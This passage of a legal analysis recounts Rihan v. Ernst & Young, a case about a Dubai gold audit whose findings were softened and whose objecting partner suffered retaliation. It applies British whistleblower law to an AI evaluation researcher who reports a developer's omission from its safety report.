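If the same researcher worked for a non-profit in California, the directive would probably not apply. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code might not help, because it protects reports of violations of state, federal or local law, but the researcher reported a violation of EU law to an EU authority. If the omission also appeared to violate SB 53, it would be safer for the researcher to tell California's attorney general too.

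## An Ernst and Young partner's claim over a gold audit

Raphaël Halet took PwC's documents to a journalist, but Amjad Rihan, a partner at the rival accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY), first spent months trying to persuade his firm to report what his team had found at a gold refiner in Dubai. EY put another partner in charge and helped the refiner obscure the findings, and Rihan resigned. British whistleblower law did not cover him because he worked abroad. Justice Timothy Kerr of the High Court in London nevertheless awarded him about $11 million in *Rihan v. Ernst & Young Global Ltd and others* (2020). Kerr ruled that EY had a duty to take reasonable care not to cost Rihan his earnings by conducting the audit unethically.

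### What the auditors found at Kaloti

Rihan led EY's sustainability work in the Middle East. In February 2013 EY's Dubai office agreed to examine whether Kaloti, the city's largest gold refiner, had sourced its gold responsibly during 2012. This review resembled an AI evaluator's work more closely than a financial audit would, and the person in charge did not have to be a qualified accountant.

The DMCC, a Dubai government body that both regulated and promoted the local gold trade, required the audit. EY also agreed to apply the standards of the London Bullion Market Association (LBMA), an international trade body. EY would write a confidential report on Kaloti's practices. Kaloti would then publish its own account of its compliance, and EY would publish an opinion on whether that account was fair.

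On 5 March members of Rihan's team visited Kaloti. They calculated that it had done about $5.2 billion of cash business in 2012. They saw about four tonnes of bars that looked like silver. A member of the Kaloti family scanned the bars to show the team that they were mostly gold, and explained that the silver coating got around Morocco's limits on gold exports. EY accepted at the trial that there were reasonable grounds to suspect money laundering. Kaloti, which was not a party to the case, later told the DMCC that the auditors had misunderstood its staff, but Kerr did not believe this.

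### How the reports changed

The DMCC worried that bad ratings would damage Dubai's reputation. It asked whether EY could review the first three months of 2013 instead of 2012, and whether this would improve the result. EY managers suggested relabelling the work a "gap analysis" and starting again with a later period. The DMCC then changed its reporting rules during the audit, so that the overall rating would appear only in the confidential report.

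EY staff also edited the account that Kaloti was supposed to write itself. They replaced "Morocco" with "a North African country" and the silver-coated bars with "documentary irregularities". The edited version still disclosed a "zero tolerance" breach, the most serious kind, and neither Kaloti nor the DMCC wanted it published. EY re-interviewed a member of the original team, who was "100% sure" that Kaloti's managers had known about the false documents. EY then let the DMCC decide how serious the breach was.

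| Version | Silver-coated gold | Cash | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY's confidential report, June 2013 | Described as high risk | Described as high risk | High-risk non-compliance |
| Public reports signed in September, never released | "Documentary irregularities" | Risk admitted, but not the $5.2 billion | A past "zero tolerance" breach, with a favourable opinion from EY |
| Public reports of 27 November | Not mentioned | Only the steps taken to reduce its use | "Fully compliant" after corrective action, with a favourable opinion from EY |

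EY narrowed the period, used vaguer words and emphasised what Kaloti had since improved. It could make these changes without inventing a result. An AI evaluator who comments on a developer's draft safety report could gradually do the same, through edits that might each seem defensible.

### Rihan's objections and resignation

Rihan took his concerns to his managers, who told him that EY's global leaders should decide. He feared how the Dubai authorities might react, and in July he left the city with his family. On 23 July he wrote to EY's chief executive and other leaders, urging them to disclose the findings and end the engagement unless EY could report them objectively. Auditors were supposed to report zero tolerance breaches under LBMA guidance. Rihan warned that he would act alone if EY did not act.

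Mark Otty, who ran EY's business in Europe, the Middle East, India and Africa, told Rihan that the firm looked after its people and that he would look into a transfer. Kerr found that Otty had no intention of arranging one. EY's regional lawyer, Hervé Labaude, warned Rihan of "consequences" for his partnership if he refused to sign the reports. He refused, and in August another partner took over. In September EY asked Rihan to return to Dubai.

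In October Rihan's lawyers asked EY to publish the findings. Later that month he began giving information and documents to Global Witness, a campaigning organisation. He resigned on 12 January 2014, after EY's lawyers said their clients would probably dismiss him if he missed a meeting. Global Witness and the BBC made the story public in February.

No EY firm sued Rihan, but he had great difficulty finding work. A contact told him that a PwC partner who had approached him about a job now considered him "too hot" to recruit. In April 2015, after an audit by another firm, the DMCC removed Kaloti from its list of approved refiners.

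### A duty to provide an ethically safe workplace

Britain's whistleblower law, part of the Employment Rights Act 1996, generally covers only people who ordinarily work in Great Britain. Rihan was also a partner in a Middle Eastern EY firm, while the four EY entities he sued were British and had never employed him. He therefore had to sue for negligence, but English law does not normally require an employer to protect people's earnings after they leave.

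Rihan first argued that EY should have found him work elsewhere because he reasonably feared for his safety in Dubai. Kerr agreed that the fear was reasonable but rejected the claim. He reasoned that an employer must protect staff from injury, but that someone who refuses to work in a dangerous place cannot sue in negligence for the value of a whole career.

Rihan's other argument concerned the audit itself, and on this one Kerr recognised a new duty. To recognise one, an English court asks whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the parties' relationship was close enough, and whether the duty would be fair, just and reasonable. The harm was easy to foresee because Rihan had told EY's leaders that they might "end up going separate ways". The relationship was close enough because those leaders had taken control of the audit, despite the formal divisions between EY's firms.

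On fairness, Kerr relied mainly on two earlier decisions. One made a company liable for a careless reference that ruined a man's career in insurance. The other let former employees of a corrupt bank claim for the stigma of having worked there. Kerr thought it was "not a huge leap" from a duty to provide a physically safe workplace to a duty to provide an "ethically safe" one. The duty would also require only what EY already had to do under professional ethics.

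EY argued that it and Rihan had different professional opinions, that it had followed the local regulator's rules, and that it owed Kaloti confidentiality. Kerr replied that confidentiality was not absolute, because EY's contract with Kaloti allowed disclosures that professional rules required, and the audit standard the two firms had chosen incorporated the international ethics code for accountants. He concluded that EY was at least permitted to tell the LBMA. OpenAI's published contract excerpts contain no exception for professional standards. Adding one would help only if AI evaluators had an ethics code with similar authority.

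Kerr also rejected the argument that Rihan had caused his own losses by going to the media. EY had known for months that he might disclose the findings.

The new duty is narrow. It covers people who worked on the audit and refused to go along with the misconduct, but probably not a colleague who was unhappy but stayed quiet. Replacing Rihan was not itself a breach, because it put some distance between him and the misconduct. Most importantly, Kerr would not have recognised the duty if Rihan could have used the whistleblower statute. He called the case an "outlier" whose facts would "rarely if ever recur".

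### The appeal and later cases

The exact award was $10,843,941 plus £117,950, according to *Ernst & Young*, a summary by Leigh Day, the law firm that represented Rihan. EY appealed but withdrew in December 2020, before the hearing. Byrne's *EY drops appeal against $10.8M penalty payment to former employee who sued* reported that Rihan would receive the full amount. Because EY withdrew, the Court of Appeal never decided whether the duty exists, and other High Court judges are free to disagree with Kerr.

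No later English court is known to have awarded damages for breach of the same duty. In *Benyatov v. Credit Suisse*, a banker sought compensation from his employer after a Romanian court convicted him over work he had done for it. He lost in the High Court in 2022 and on appeal in 2023, largely because the bank had no reason to foresee the conviction. The decision is consistent with Kerr's ruling, since Rihan had repeatedly warned EY, but does not extend that ruling.

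Romney and Jolly, in *Whistleblowers*, saw the ruling as a new option for people the British statute doesn't cover, but expected it to apply only in very specific situations. The Human Rights Law Centre's *British Court accepts duty of care to protect whistleblowers in novel circumstances* suggested that Australian law might contain a similar duty.

### Who counts as a worker in Britain

An evaluator who works in Britain would normally have to use the statute. It protects "workers", who include employees and anyone else with a contract to do work personally, unless the other party is a client or customer of the person's own business. A freelance tester who works mainly for one developer may well qualify, but a consultant with many clients may not. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that a partner in a British law firm was a worker, so Rihan might have qualified if he had worked in London.

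The statute also covers agency staff and others whom one organisation supplies to work for another, unless they largely set their own terms. The receiving organisation can count as their employer if it substantially determines those terms. A researcher sent by an evaluation organisation to work inside a developer could try to use this rule, but the developer would reply that the organisation was providing an independent evaluation, not supplying staff.

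It is unclear whether non-executive directors are protected. A director with a contract to serve personally may be a worker, but the company can argue that the director merely holds an office. Human rights law has helped some office-holders. In 2019 the Supreme Court extended whistleblower protection to a judge, and in 2024 an appeal tribunal ordered a lower tribunal to reconsider an unpaid charity trustee's claim. These decisions would be less useful to an unpaid adviser who holds no office.

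A worker may report a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to anyone's health or safety, and the danger need not threaten a minimum number of deaths. The breach can occur abroad and involve foreign law, so a researcher in London could report a Californian developer's suspected violation of SB 53. Workers can also report a problem to another organisation that is responsible for it, which means the researcher could use the developer's hotline. The pending US federal bill would not protect such a report. Reports to an outside authority are easiest to protect if the authority is on an official list for that subject. Other disclosures, including those to the media, must meet stricter conditions.

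The statute cancels any agreement between a worker and an employer that would prevent a protected report. EY's lawyers argued that this did not affect the confidentiality agreement between EY and Kaloti. An AI developer could make the same argument about its access agreement with an evaluation organisation.

Reform has so far done little for outsiders. The charity Protect wants the law to cover non-executive directors, trustees, volunteers and more of the self-employed, but the Employment Rights Act 2025 did not broaden the definition of a worker to include them. Baroness Kramer and other members of the House of Lords tried to add an Office of the Whistleblower to the bill in 2025, but the act did not create one. The act did make sexual harassment an express subject for protected reports from April 2026, and it provides for a six-month time limit for tribunal claims instead of three months.

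### Retaliation by the evaluator's own firm

Rihan's own firm threatened his career, just as Arthur Andersen had sidelined Carl Bass. Enron had asked Andersen to remove Bass, but Kerr did not find that Kaloti or the DMCC asked EY to remove Rihan, although both objected to his findings. EY's managers wanted the dispute over for their own reasons. Gold audits were a promising new business, and some managers feared that EY would lose its licence in Dubai.

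Kerr rejected Rihan's claim that EY's leaders had conspired to injure him. He found that their main purpose was to stop the complaints and finish the audits, and that they were "sanguine" about the likely harm to Rihan. An evaluation organisation could treat a researcher the same way without malice. Its leaders might believe that one disputed finding was not worth losing the access that all their other work depended on.

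The temptation may be greater for a small non-profit that depends on a few developers than it was for EY, which had about 160,000 staff and could have survived without its Dubai business.

EY's written policy encouraged staff to take disagreements to the next level of authority. Rihan followed it, and the people at the top overruled him. An evaluation organisation would do better to send such disputes to someone with no responsibility for relations with developers, such as an independent board member. It could also require written reasons for any change to a rating, and disclose in the published report if the lead evaluator declined to sign. EY signed the Kaloti reports in the firm's name alone, so readers could not tell that the original partner had refused to sign.

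### The test case

Suppose the researcher in the test case works in Britain.

| Claim | Likely position under the British statute |
|---|---|
| Researcher against the evaluation organisation | Likely, if the report went to a suitable recipient |
| Researcher against the developer | Unlikely, unless the developer largely set the researcher's terms of work |
| Evaluation organisation against the developer | No |
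| Paid individual contractor against the developer | Likely, unless the developer is a client of the contractor's own business |
| Unpaid adviser against the developer | Unlikely |
| Director against the developer | Uncertain |

An unfair dismissal claim would succeed only if the researcher's report was the main reason for the dismissal. The organisation could argue that it dismissed the researcher mainly to regain access to the developer's models. A tribunal might not accept that these were separate reasons, since the developer had ended access because of the report. Within seven days of the dismissal, the researcher can also ask the tribunal to order that their pay continue until the case is decided.

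If the researcher worked in Dubai for a British organisation, the statute would probably not apply. Kerr's duty might not help either, because it concerns misconduct in the evaluator's own work. In the test case, the developer left out the result, and the organisation may have reported it accurately. If so, the organisation would have treated the researcher badly but would not have conducted the evaluation unethically. AB 1405's employee clause has the same gap, because it covers only reports about the auditor.

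The researcher's claim would be much stronger if the organisation had helped the developer write the misleading safety report, told the researcher to endorse it and threatened their job when they refused. Even then, the claim would be against the organisation, not the developer. Kerr held EY's British entities liable because they controlled the audit, and a developer that merely ended access would not have controlled the evaluation in that way.
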